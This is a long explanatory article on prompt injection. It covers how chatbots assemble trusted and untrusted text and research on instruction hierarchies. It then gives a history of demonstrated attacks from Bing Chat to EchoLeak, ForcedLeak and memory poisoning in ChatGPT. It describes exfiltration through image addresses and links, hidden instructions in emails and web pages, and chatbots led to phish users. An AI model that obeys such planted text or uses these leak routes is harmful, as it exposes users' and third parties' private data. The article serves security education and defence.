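# What prompt injection means for people and businesses that use AI chatbots

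## How prompt injection works and whom it can harm

Prompt injection is an attack on chatbots and other software built on large language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next. An attacker places instructions in text the model reads, and the model follows them even though neither its user nor its operator authorised them. The operator is the business that provides the chatbot to customers or staff and decides what it may do. The instructions can be in an email, web page, shared document or product review, all of which chatbots now read on people's behalf, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into a server.

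The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and was popularised by the software developer Simon Willison. He borrowed it from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form field, such as the one for a surname, and the database runs them. Both attacks exploit the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, as Willison explained in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

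In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the chat. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, gives the example of a car dealer's chatbot that may offer cars from a catalogue. A customer tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar. OpenAI wants the model to refuse. If it agrees, the harm falls on the dealer. In indirect injection, the attacker hides the instructions in content the chatbot reads for someone else. The attacker may never use the chatbot, and the person using it has typed nothing unusual.

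People often confuse both with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get forbidden content for themselves, such as a recipe for napalm. Willison objects that developers who make this mistake tend to ignore prompt injection, because they see a model's embarrassing answer as a problem for the model's maker. The techniques do overlap. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) counts a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates text of higher authority. But unlike a successful jailbreaker, the victim of an indirect injection did not ask for the result and may not find out about it.

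### One sequence of text

A chat window shows separate speech bubbles, but the model receives a single text that the software around it has assembled. OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025), a guide to the format behind the company's openly downloadable gpt-oss models, shows the assembly in full:

1. The software writes a system message with the model's identity, the date and any built-in tools.
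2. It adds the operator's instructions and a list of further tools the model may call.
3. It adds the user's request.
4. The model generates a call to a tool, for instance to look up the weather or fetch email, and the software runs that tool.
5. The software appends the tool's output to the end of the text and runs the model again over everything so far. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the model produces a final answer.

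(OpenAI's word for whoever writes the instructions in step 2 is "developer". Here that party is the operator, and the developer is the company that makes the chatbot or the model under it.)

A marker at the start of each part of the input identifies its source. The software then converts everything, including the markers, into tokens, which are numbers that represent words or pieces of words. The model processes the tokens as one long sequence, so a stranger's email and the operator's rules arrive in the same form, perhaps a few hundred tokens apart.

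Models follow the markers only because they are trained to. OpenAI ranks system messages highest, followed by instructions from the operator, the user and tools. Its *Model Spec* gives tool output and quoted text "No Authority" unless a higher-ranking source delegates some. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes how the company teaches this ranking. Its researchers wrote practice conversations in which a higher-ranking message sets a simple rule, such as answering only yes or no, and a lower-ranking message tries to get the model to break it. A script checked each reply and rewarded the model for keeping the rule. After this training, a version of GPT-5 Mini scored 0.95 on conflicts between system and user messages, up from 0.84. Despite this gain, training does not make a model refuse every time, as a permission check in ordinary software does. *Steering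 Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which the ranking proved brittle in commercial models.

Ye and colleagues looked inside models for the reason. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of the source markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. The researchers then relabelled real users' messages as tool output. Text that sounded like a user still registered as user text, despite the new label. Across four models, the classifier gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88 percent and "tool" no more than 20 percent.

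The same measure predicted which attacks would work. The researchers tried 1,000 times to get an agent, a chatbot that can also take actions with tools, to leak a file after reading a web page. The attack succeeded 2 percent of the time when the planted command registered least strongly as user text, and 70 percent of the time when it registered most strongly. All four models in the labelling experiment were mid-sized, so the largest commercial models may separate sources better.

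Training data may also teach models to trust tool text too much. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) found cases where the ranking was inverted and tool text carried more weight than it should. The paper speculates that models learn to defer to search results and program output because, during training, these are usually a better authority on the facts than the user.

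Better labels would not fully solve the problem. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that whether a message is an instruction or data depends on the rest of the conversation. In an example from the *Model Spec*, a user asks the assistant to follow new security procedures on a company wiki page that an attacker has altered. A chatbot that ignored every instruction in outside text could not do what this user asked, even when the page was genuine.

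### Databases, language models and the confused deputy

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues that the comparison with SQL injection misleads people. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote it for security staff who had spent years protecting websites and assumed that the remedy for SQL injection would also work against prompt injection.

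SQL injection has a remedy because a database can keep commands, which it carries out, separate from data, which it stores or uses in a query. With a parameterised query, the programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the visitor's text separately, so the database engine cannot interpret that text as a command, whatever it contains.

A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. The instruction to score and the CV both reach the model as tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them together, so a hidden line in the CV asking for the candidate's approval can work as an instruction. On this view, training, labels and detectors all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks.

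David C compares language models to a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that an attacker tricks into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair the classic kind, but he calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy" because he sees no repair that removes the risk. He would judge a system by the worst that could happen if the attacker controlled its tools directly. He therefore advises using ordinary software to limit what the chatbot can do.

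"Inherently" is stronger than the argument supports, because predicting the next token does not by itself rule out a model that reliably treats an email as data. Ye and colleagues list training models to separate data from instructions as an open problem. David C argues at one point that the risk can't be mitigated, but elsewhere he sees "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. Nobody today can offer the guarantee that a database provides, and this matters for security because an attacker chooses which case to try and can try again. Willison notes that models do not respond identically each time, so an email that fails once may work later. He also regards a filter that catches 95 percent of attacks as a failure by the standards of web security.

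### A stranger's email in the inbox

Suppose an office worker asks a chatbot to summarise the morning's inbox. A connector, which gives the chatbot access to the worker's mail, fetches thirty messages. The software adds their text to the chatbot's input, after the operator's instructions and the worker's request. One of the messages is from a stranger, and part of it is addressed to the chatbot. This is called a zero-click attack because the worker only has to use the chatbot as usual, without opening the message or clicking on anything.

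Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. These were attempts, and what an attacker gains from one depends on what the chatbot can do.

If the chatbot can only answer, the stranger can change its summary. The chatbot might leave out a bank's fraud warning, or present the stranger's email as an urgent notice from the IT department with a number to ring. The attack still works only if the worker acts on the false line, but that line now comes from a tool the worker trusts and appears alongside twenty-nine accurate ones.

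If the chatbot can also read all the worker's mail, the stranger's text can make it search for password resets, salary letters or a contract under negotiation without the worker asking. These searches can reach years of correspondence instead of one morning's. The results go into the text the chatbot is processing and perhaps into its answer. Only the worker sees that answer, so the stranger has not yet obtained the private data.

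If the chatbot can also send mail, it can forward what it found. Password reset emails are especially valuable because each may give access to another account. In Willison's example, the assistant forwards the reset emails and then deletes them from the inbox, so the worker is unlikely to notice. The chatbot can also write to colleagues from the worker's real address, and some of those colleagues will have chatbots that read their mail too.

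*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of indirect injection in which the stranger plants false facts instead of instructions. The mail service fills in an email's sender field, but the stranger controls the body and can lay it out so that the model mistakes part of it for a separate email from one of the worker's colleagues. The chatbot still does the task it was given, but its summary includes a request the colleague never made. Defences that look for planted instructions tend to miss this. In the paper's tests of well-defended agents, planted instructions almost never worked, while planted data worked up to half the time.

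### What data theft requires

According to Willison, exfiltration, the sending of private data to an attacker, requires three conditions at once. The chatbot must have access to private data, take in untrusted content, and have a way to send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Anybody can send an email, so an inbox exposes the chatbot to untrusted content, and it also supplies private data as soon as the worker switches the connector on. The attacker then needs a way to get that data out, which even a chatbot that can only write answers can provide. If the chat window loads images from the web, the model can generate an image address that contains private text, and the worker's computer sends that text to the attacker's server when it fetches the image. A link does the same once the worker clicks on it. A chatbot that can't send email can therefore still leak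 the thirty messages in front of it, and one that can search the whole mailbox can leak far more.

Willison writes that when researchers demonstrated thefts of this kind, vendors usually responded by blocking the route used to send the data out. This stops the theft but leaves the model just as likely to follow instructions in a stranger's text. It also does little to protect users who combine connectors from different makers. One connector may read mail, another may open private files and a third may post to the web, and no vendor chose that combination or can vouch for its safety.

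The three conditions cover only theft, which Willison came to see as their weakness. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), he welcomed a broader rule from Meta, the "Agents Rule of Two". Meta's researchers extended the condition on external communication to include any power to change things, such as deleting a file or altering a record. Under their rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the power to change things or communicate externally. Willison soon noticed that this still allows an agent to read untrusted text and change things, which may do damage even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that access to any system that matters already counts as sensitive access.

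### The consequences and the people who bear them

Prompt injection can lead to stolen data, altered answers or unwanted actions. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in October 2025, in a post that Willison quotes, that an attacker might only want to bias an agent's opinion while it shops, or might want it to fetch and leak private email or credentials. A single attack can combine all three harms. In the inbox example, forwarding the password resets is an unwanted action that steals data, and leaving the stranger's email out of the summary is an altered answer that hides the theft. When the user sees no sign of an attack in the answer, it takes longer for anyone to start limiting the damage.

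Prompt injection most obviously harms the user, but an attacker who steals email from the user's mailbox can also get other people's private information, such as a client's medical letter or a colleague's salary. Those people never chose to connect a chatbot to anything. The attacker can also take the employer's contracts, plans and customer records, and the employer may have to answer for messages sent from a staff address.

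The operator may be an employer that gives its staff an assistant, or a shop or airline whose customers use its chatbot. When customers use the chatbot, the attacker may be one of them, as with the one-dollar car, and the operator may lose money or expose one customer's records to another. The developer has to fix the weakness that let the attack through and explain it to everyone else who uses the same model.

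One web page with hidden text may alter what a chatbot tells anyone who asks about a product or a person. Some of the people harmed will not have used a chatbot. In David C's recruiting example, the employer interviews the wrong candidate, and a better one who wrote an honest CV misses out on an interview.

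## 2022 to 2024: from leaked instructions to stolen conversations

In spring 2022 Preamble, an AI safety start-up, was using OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to sort text into categories when it found that commands inside the text could override the task. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company first emailed OpenAI on 3 May, and OpenAI acknowledged the email within half an hour. Preamble called the flaw "command injection" and made its report public on 22 September. By then other people were getting credit for the discovery, so Preamble had a motive for giving this account. But *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), an article for the security company NCC Group, also dates the first report to May and attributes it to Jon Cefalu of Preamble.

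Most people heard about the problem from Riley Goodside, a data researcher who posted experiments on Twitter on 11 September. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an order to output a silly phrase instead, and GPT-3 output the phrase. Goodside then warned GPT-3 in his instructions that the text might contain tricks, but the attack still worked.

Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day. A Twitter user had used the phrase in May, but Willison arrived at it independently. Willison (2022) pointed out in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that companies were already building products by attaching a customer's text to their own instructions, so Goodside's trick would work on those products too. He hoped OpenAI would offer one input for instructions and another for data. A reader replied that one version of GPT-3 already had separate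 inputs and that the attack still worked on it. Someone else suggested using a second model to look for attacks, but Marco Buono produced an example attack containing an instruction for the second model to report that nothing was wrong. Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that his amusement was turning to "genuine concern".

### Pranks on bots

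Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs, ran a GPT-3 bot on Twitter that posted positive replies to tweets about remote work. On 15 September 2022, a few users discovered that the bot would follow instructions they put in such a tweet. According to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022), hundreds of people tried it before the bot shut down. One of them got the bot to threaten to overthrow the president. Another got it to reveal its original instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work.

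Willison told Ars Technica that the damage varied, and that an attack "likely doesn't matter", apart from an embarrassing screenshot, if only the person using the tool sees its output. That was a fair description of most products in 2022. The Remoteli.io bot had no private data and could only tweet, so only its operator was harmed. The same was true of a car dealer in 2023, when customers made fun of its chatbot.

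Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a search chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a small group of testers. The next day Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got it to print the instructions that the software placed before every conversation. The instructions gave the chatbot the codename Sydney, told it not to disclose that name, and set rules about its tone, copyright and offensive jokes.

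A language model can easily invent such a document, so Liu's list needed checking. Another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list a day later by posing as a developer at OpenAI, and Microsoft confirmed the following week that it was genuine. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) adds that Liu's original wording had stopped working by the Friday, but he found another way to get the list. The leak was a minor loss of secrecy for Microsoft and did not harm any users.

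### A web page that turns a chatbot on its user

Bing Chat could also read web pages, which meant that people other than its user could put text in front of it. Kai Greshake, a security researcher at the German company Sequire Technology, had been studying this with five colleagues, and their paper gave indirect injection its name. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, tested the attack on three kinds of system:

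- **Mock applications.** The researchers built chat apps on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model and gave them imitation tools for search, web pages, email, an address book and memory. The tools returned only prepared content and could not reach any real system.
- **Bing Chat.** This ran on GPT-4. A sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser let it read the page the user had open, if the user had switched that feature on. The researchers put their planted text in files on their own computers, so that no member of the public could come across it.
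- **GitHub Copilot.** This tool suggests code to programmers as they type.

They sorted the possible harms into six kinds and demonstrated each one.

| Harm | What the researchers demonstrated |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Bing Chat coaxed a user into giving a real name, then offered a link with which to send it out |
| Fraud | Bing Chat told the user that they had won a gift card and had to verify their account |
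| Malware | Bing Chat recommended harmful links; a mock email assistant forwarded the planted text to the user's contacts |
| Intrusion | A mock app fetched fresh orders from an imitation attacker's server, and another stored the planted text in its memory |
| Manipulated content | Bing Chat denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, gave wrong summaries and added undisclosed advertising |
| Loss of service | Bing Chat timed out, returned links without text or searched for the wrong thing |

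In the information-gathering test, the planted text gave Bing Chat a goal and told it not to arouse suspicion, but did not suggest a topic or a technique. A researcher, playing a user, asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans and job. When the researcher claimed to be a journalist, the chatbot asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an exclusive website and a personal code based on that name. Greshake and colleagues had in mind a government that wanted to identify journalists or whistleblowers and could plant text on pages they were likely to visit.

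In another test, the researchers planted text instructing Bing Chat not to use *The New York Times* as a source. When they asked about the newspaper, Bing Chat replied that the newspaper had lost its credibility and searched for evidence to support this. In one session the answer did have a source, but it was an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's "verified" badge, which had nothing to do with the newspaper's accuracy.

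The first version of the paper relied on mock applications. Greshake told Vice that the team got access to Bing Chat after releasing the paper and found that the attack worked there too (*Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*). In a later public demonstration, a web page containing text in font size zero made Bing Chat try to find out the user's name. It also made the chatbot adopt a pirate accent, though the attack did not require one. In another example, Bing Chat said it was placing an order and needed the user's credit card number. Greshake explained on the demonstration's site that users only had to chat with Bing while the page was open, even if they didn't ask about the page. An attacker could also plant the text in a comment on someone else's site.

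Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often their attacks succeeded, and they mostly described individual sessions. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, or to ChatGPT's new plugins. Their attack on GitHub Copilot worked in small examples but was much less effective in larger programs. Some of Bing Chat's attempts at persuasion were too blatant to fool many people. However, the researchers reported that their first draft of the planted text often worked, and they left in the spelling mistakes to show this.

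They had kept their text off the public web, so they also could not show that a search would bring it to a stranger. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, provided a harmless example by adding white text, invisible to human visitors, to his online biography. The text asked Bing to mention cows. Bing later generated a biography of him that said he had won several awards "but unfortunately none for his work with cows". MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) described both this example and Greshake's tests.

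Willison's reassurance from 2022 no longer applied because it assumed that the attacker and the user were the same person, as they were when Liu questioned Bing Chat. An attacker who writes a web page for the chatbot to read does not see its answer and does not need to. The user sees the answer, and the user's name, card number and mailbox are at risk. Microsoft's filters did not yet account for this. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but Greshake and colleagues found that similar text got through when the chatbot read it from a page.

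The researchers had told OpenAI and Microsoft about the technique before publishing. Microsoft told Vice that it worked only in the preview version of Edge and that the company was taking action to protect customers. A month later, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's AI security work, told MIT Technology Review, "There is no silver bullet at this point."

### How an image or a link carries a conversation away

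Greshake's chatbot had to persuade its user to reveal information. Other researchers soon made that unnecessary by exploiting the way chat windows display pictures.

As in the inbox example, the attack sends the private text out in the address of an image. Chatbots format their answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to indicate headings, links and images, so a model that only generates text can still make the user's browser load a picture. The planted instructions tell the model to add a summary of the conversation to the end of the image's address, and the browser requests that address as soon as the answer appears. In April 2023, Willison (2023) described a version by Roman Samoilenko that used an image one pixel wide so the user would see nothing.

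Chat services such as Slack and Discord fetch any posted link to show a preview, so a link can leak text without anyone clicking it (Willison, 2024). If a chatbot posts a link with the text in its address, the service sends that text to the linked site when it fetches the preview.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, had found and reported the image leak in eleven products by the end of 2024. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) lists them, and their makers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. His test on Bing Chat, described in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, needed only a comment or an advertisement on a page the user was reading. Bing Chat conversed normally for two turns, then generated an image address that sent a secret from elsewhere on the page to Rehberger's server.

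Most vendors fixed the leak within weeks or a few months. Anthropic took two weeks in July 2023. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* shows that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, then loaded such images only after the user clicked a button. Microsoft took just under ten weeks and limited Bing Chat to images from a few of its own addresses.

In September 2023, Google's chatbot, Bard, gained access to users' email and documents. Google already restricted the addresses to which Bard could send data, but Rehberger, working with Greshake and Joseph Thacker, found a way to receive data at an address the rule allowed. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how a planted Google document made Bard send out the start of the user's conversation. An attacker could have shared such a document with a victim who had not asked for it. Google confirmed a fix a month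 after the report.

OpenAI was the slowest. Rehberger reported the leak in ChatGPT on 9 April 2023, and Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)* records the company's decision as "won't fix". In December, the day after Rehberger demonstrated the leak live on a consenting volunteer, ChatGPT began asking an OpenAI service whether an image address was safe before loading it. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, small amounts of text could still get out, and the check existed only in the web version. The iPhone app remained open to the original attack.

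Smaller companies sometimes did not recognise the problem. In late November 2023, the security company PromptArmor reported the leak to Writer.com, an AI writing service. Writer replied that it did not consider this a security issue because, it said, customers' real accounts could not open websites. PromptArmor disputed that in *Data exfiltration from Writer.com via indirect prompt injection*, published on 15 December. Four days later, it heard that the leak had been fixed.

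From 2023, plugins connected ChatGPT to other companies' services and gave attackers methods that didn't require an image. Rehberger showed that a web page could make ChatGPT steal a user's email through a plugin from the automation company Zapier. The fix was to ask the user before sending any mail. Through another plugin, Chat with Code, a web page could change a programmer's private code collections on GitHub to public. OpenAI removed that plugin and eventually dropped plugins altogether.

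### What changed in 2024

The first leaks mostly exposed the current conversation or page. In 2024 vendors connected chatbots to larger stores of private material, so the same weaknesses could expose more. In February Rehberger reported an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used text planted in an email. The text made Copilot search the user's inbox for sensitive information and put what it found into a link, in characters the user could not see. The attacker got the information only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July.

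#### Slack AI and private channels

Slack is a workplace chat service with public channels that all staff can read and private channels for invited members. Slack AI answered questions by searching every message its user was allowed to read. In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* showed that an attacker could obtain data from a private channel they did not belong to by posting instructions in a public one. The victim did not have to be a member of the public channel.

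In the example Willison (2024) explains, an employee keeps an API key, a kind of password for software, in a private channel. When the employee asks Slack AI about the key, the search also picks up the attacker's message, and the answer contains a link with the key attached. Clicking the link sends the key to the attacker. The leak happened because Slack AI combined the two messages in one answer, even though Slack's permissions worked as designed. The employee was entitled to read both messages, and the attacker never opened the private channel.

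PromptArmor wrote that attackers could steal anything in a private channel. Slack (2024) described the same flaw as a way to "phish users for certain data" under "very limited and specific circumstances". Slack was right that the demonstrated attack needed a click. It also needed an account in the victim's workspace, which is why SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* treated it as an insider threat. But a large company's workspace may have thousands of members, and Slack AI had just begun to read uploaded documents, which might carry hidden text from outside. Slack released a patch on 20 August, the day PromptArmor published, and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

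#### False entries in ChatGPT's memory

In 2024 ChatGPT also gained memory, and OpenAI did not require users to approve each new entry. Rehberger found that a web page, a document or an image could make ChatGPT save whatever the attacker wanted. The entry could be a false fact about the user or an instruction. In one test, a planted entry made ChatGPT refuse to answer any further questions.

His most serious demonstration combined memory with the old image leak. OpenAI's ChatGPT app for Mac lacked the safety check on image addresses. Rehberger planted a memory entry that told ChatGPT to send out everything the user typed, and the app did so in conversation after conversation. Greshake and colleagues had shown something similar in their mock application, but its user had to ask the app to look at its notes, while ChatGPT added its memories to new conversations automatically. Closing the malicious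 page or starting a new chat therefore didn't stop the leak, and the user had to find and delete the entry.

OpenAI at first closed Rehberger's report about planted memories, saying it was a safety issue, not a security flaw. After he demonstrated the theft, it blocked the image route in the Mac app in September 2024, but web pages could still plant memories. That December, Rehberger presented a version in which the planted memory made ChatGPT regularly check a server for new instructions, so an attacker could change the goal long after the first visit.

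#### Morris II, an email worm in a laboratory

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next. The mock email assistant that forwarded planted text to its user's contacts was a simple worm written in ordinary language. In March 2024 three researchers, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi, published a more developed one, Morris II, named after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988.

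The researchers built their own email assistants on commercial models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. Each assistant stored incoming mail, looked up relevant old messages when it drafted a reply, and could send the reply without a person checking it. The attack email contained instructions to copy those instructions into the reply, along with private details from the stored messages. The recipient's assistant then stored the reply, including the private details and the instructions, and the process could start again the next time it drafted an answer.

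The worm never left the researchers' test systems. It depended on assistants that answer email unsupervised, which few people used in early 2024. The research was a warning about a design that companies were considering, but it did not show that any product on sale could spread the worm. The researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI, and OpenAI responded that it was making its systems more resilient and that developers should guard against harmful input.

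### Many demonstrations, few known victims

By the end of 2024 researchers had shown that planted text could steal conversations, misuse connected accounts and persist in memory. Rehberger had also tested a new version of Claude that could operate a computer. He used a web page to make it download and run a program that gave him control of the machine. Both his paper and Greshake's refer to "real-world" systems, meaning that the products were real. The people whose data leaked were the researchers themselves or volunteers.

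Almost all the public evidence was of this kind. A Wired article from May 2023, reposted by eduk8.me, described the incidents so far as "largely efforts by security researchers". That description also fits the best-known cases of the following year and a half, including the *Guardian*'s test of ChatGPT's search tool in December 2024. Outsiders' attacks on products in public use, such as the hijacking of the Remoteli.io bot, were mostly pranks that caused operators some embarrassment.

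This record may mean that criminals had little to gain, since few people had connected a chatbot to their mail or files and ordinary phishing still worked. It may also mean that some thefts went unnoticed. Slack said it had no evidence of stolen data, but neither Slack nor any other vendor had published a systematic search for victims. Users were unlikely to report thefts themselves, since a person whose chat window had loaded an invisible image had no reason to suspect one.

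## 2025 and after: theft from connected mailboxes, files and chat histories

When Rehberger attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024, the stolen mail left the company only if the user clicked a link. In 2025 other researchers' attacks needed no click, and vendors were connecting chatbots to far more private material. Microsoft 365 Copilot could search an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. In February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends 5 to 30 minutes gathering material for a report, and users could connect it to Gmail. ChatGPT's connectors left their trial stage that December, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Salesforce, whose software stores companies' customer records, offered Agentforce, a set of agents that answer employees' questions about those records.

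Email lets strangers add messages to an inbox but not read the others. A connected chatbot weakens that separation because it reads a stranger's message together with the owner's files and older mail. One incoming message may therefore expose everything the chatbot can read.

All the thefts described below were researchers' demonstrations. The only claim of real victims, which comes from an AI-generated summary, concerns ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT.

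### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Aim Security, a start-up that sold protection for AI systems, found EchoLeak in January 2025 and published it on 11 June. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) that the company's researchers had spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim's own account.

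The attack began with an email from outside the company. It could come from any address, and the employee did not have to open it. Microsoft's classifier was meant to stop planted instructions before they reached the model, but it missed this email. Ravia attributes this partly to a shortage of realistic examples for training such classifiers.

To answer a question, Copilot searches the employee's material for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The email therefore had no effect until the employee asked about something it seemed to cover, and the researchers had written it to come up in questions on various workplace topics. On Ravia's account, the theft required a question, so an employee who never used Copilot would have lost nothing. Goldman's less detailed account describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background, which could suggest that delivery alone was enough.

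Once the email was in the model's input, its instructions directed Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information there. The input could include the whole conversation so far, the names of the user and the organisation, and anything Copilot had just retrieved from mail, files, internal sites or Teams, which depended on the question the employee had asked. This was less than the employee's entire mailbox, but the attacker didn't need to know what information the company had or where it was kept, because Copilot searched for it and selected it.

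Aim called this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation made the model use data from inside it. This is a new name for the confused deputy problem, since Copilot used the employee's access rights on the sender's behalf.

Microsoft had two safeguards to stop stolen data from leaving Copilot. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, and its web page could load images only from a list of approved addresses, most of them Microsoft's own. Aim found gaps in both. Early versions of its attack needed the employee to click a link or accept an invitation to a website. The final version put the stolen text in an image address, as in the leaks of 2023. The employee's browser requested the image from a Microsoft service on the approved list, and that service passed the request on to the researchers' server. A later case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), points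 out that the last step of the theft therefore ran on Microsoft's own infrastructure.

The employee saw only an answer to their question. Copilot normally lists the documents and messages it has used, but the planted text could keep the email off that list, so that an employee who checked the sources would find nothing wrong.

#### The fix, and the evidence about victims

Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. It tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May, so Aim delayed publication. Gruss thought five months was very long for such a flaw, and said Microsoft had needed time to find the right teams and teach them about it. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers and told Goldman that customers did not have to do anything. It also said it was adding further "defense-in-depth measures", but its statement did not describe the changes. Ravia said no setting available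 to administrators would have stopped the attack, so customers could not have protected themselves before the fix.

A month later, Microsoft (2025) described its general approach, which is to mark untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, use classifiers to look for attacks, ask for the user's consent to some actions, and block "known data exfiltration methods" with fixed rules. Fixed rules are more dependable than a model's judgement, but they stop only the routes that are already known, and Aim had found a new one.

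Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that both records agree that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network, without an account and without the user's help. Neither score measures actual harm. Aim knew of no affected customers, and Microsoft's advisory stated that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft was in the best position to check because it runs the servers, but it also had an interest in the result, and its statement to Goldman did not explain how it had checked.

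Aim promoted EchoLeak as the first zero-click attack on a major AI application, although Bing Chat had leaked text through images without a click in 2023. Ravia argues that earlier attacks required the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious page or file, or tightly limited what the attacker could take. Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as an "extended variant" of a theft already demonstrated in a dozen products. EchoLeak was new in combining an unsolicited email, a widely used office product and access to a company's internal data.

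### Other products, other ways in and out

EchoLeak sent data through the employee's browser, where an employer's security software might have recorded the request. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on ChatGPT that left no such record. Radware connected Deep Research to a Gmail account containing a personnel email with an employee's name and home address. It then sent the account a second email containing text invisible to a human reader. When the user asked Deep Research to research the day's mail about a new employee, it read both emails and opened a web address that contained the name and home address.

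That request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser displayed nothing and the employer's network monitoring could not intercept it. OpenAI restricted the addresses from which ChatGPT could load images, but Radware observed no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open.

Radware reported a success rate of 100 percent in repeated tests but did not say how many tests it ran. The figure applies only to the final version of the email. OpenAI's safeguards had blocked the first attempts and made later ones unreliable. The user's request also closely matched the subject of the planted email. Radware argued that the same method would work through Google Drive, Outlook, Teams, GitHub and other connectors. This is plausible, but Radware had demonstrated it only with Gmail. It reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware and acknowledged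 it on 3 September.

#### A contact form at Salesforce

Many companies have a website form for people who want a salesperson to call, and Salesforce can store these enquiries directly as customer records. In September 2025 the security company Noma published ForcedLeak, an attack that placed instructions in such a form. The text stayed in the customer database until an employee asked Agentforce about the enquiry. Agentforce then carried out both the employee's request and the attacker's instructions.

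The data at risk included customers' contact details, information about deals in progress and internal messages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. The registration of one web address on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses had expired, so anyone could buy it cheaply and receive data there. Salesforce took the address back and, from 8 September, enforced a list of trusted destinations for Agentforce's output. The flaw affected only organisations that used Agentforce and had the form switched on, according to Paganini's (2025) *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*.

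Salesforce said less than Microsoft about whether there were victims. When The Register (2025) asked whether anyone had used the flaw to obtain sensitive data, the company declined to answer, which neither confirms nor rules out a theft.

#### Memories and past chats

People who have never connected an account to ChatGPT may still have shared a lot with it in their chats. Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, describes seven flaws and techniques that together put users' memories and chat history at risk. Some got an attacker's text into ChatGPT through a comment under a blog post, a website in its search results or a link that opened a chat with a question already filled in. Others sent data out of ChatGPT, hid the planted text from the user or saved it in ChatGPT's memory.

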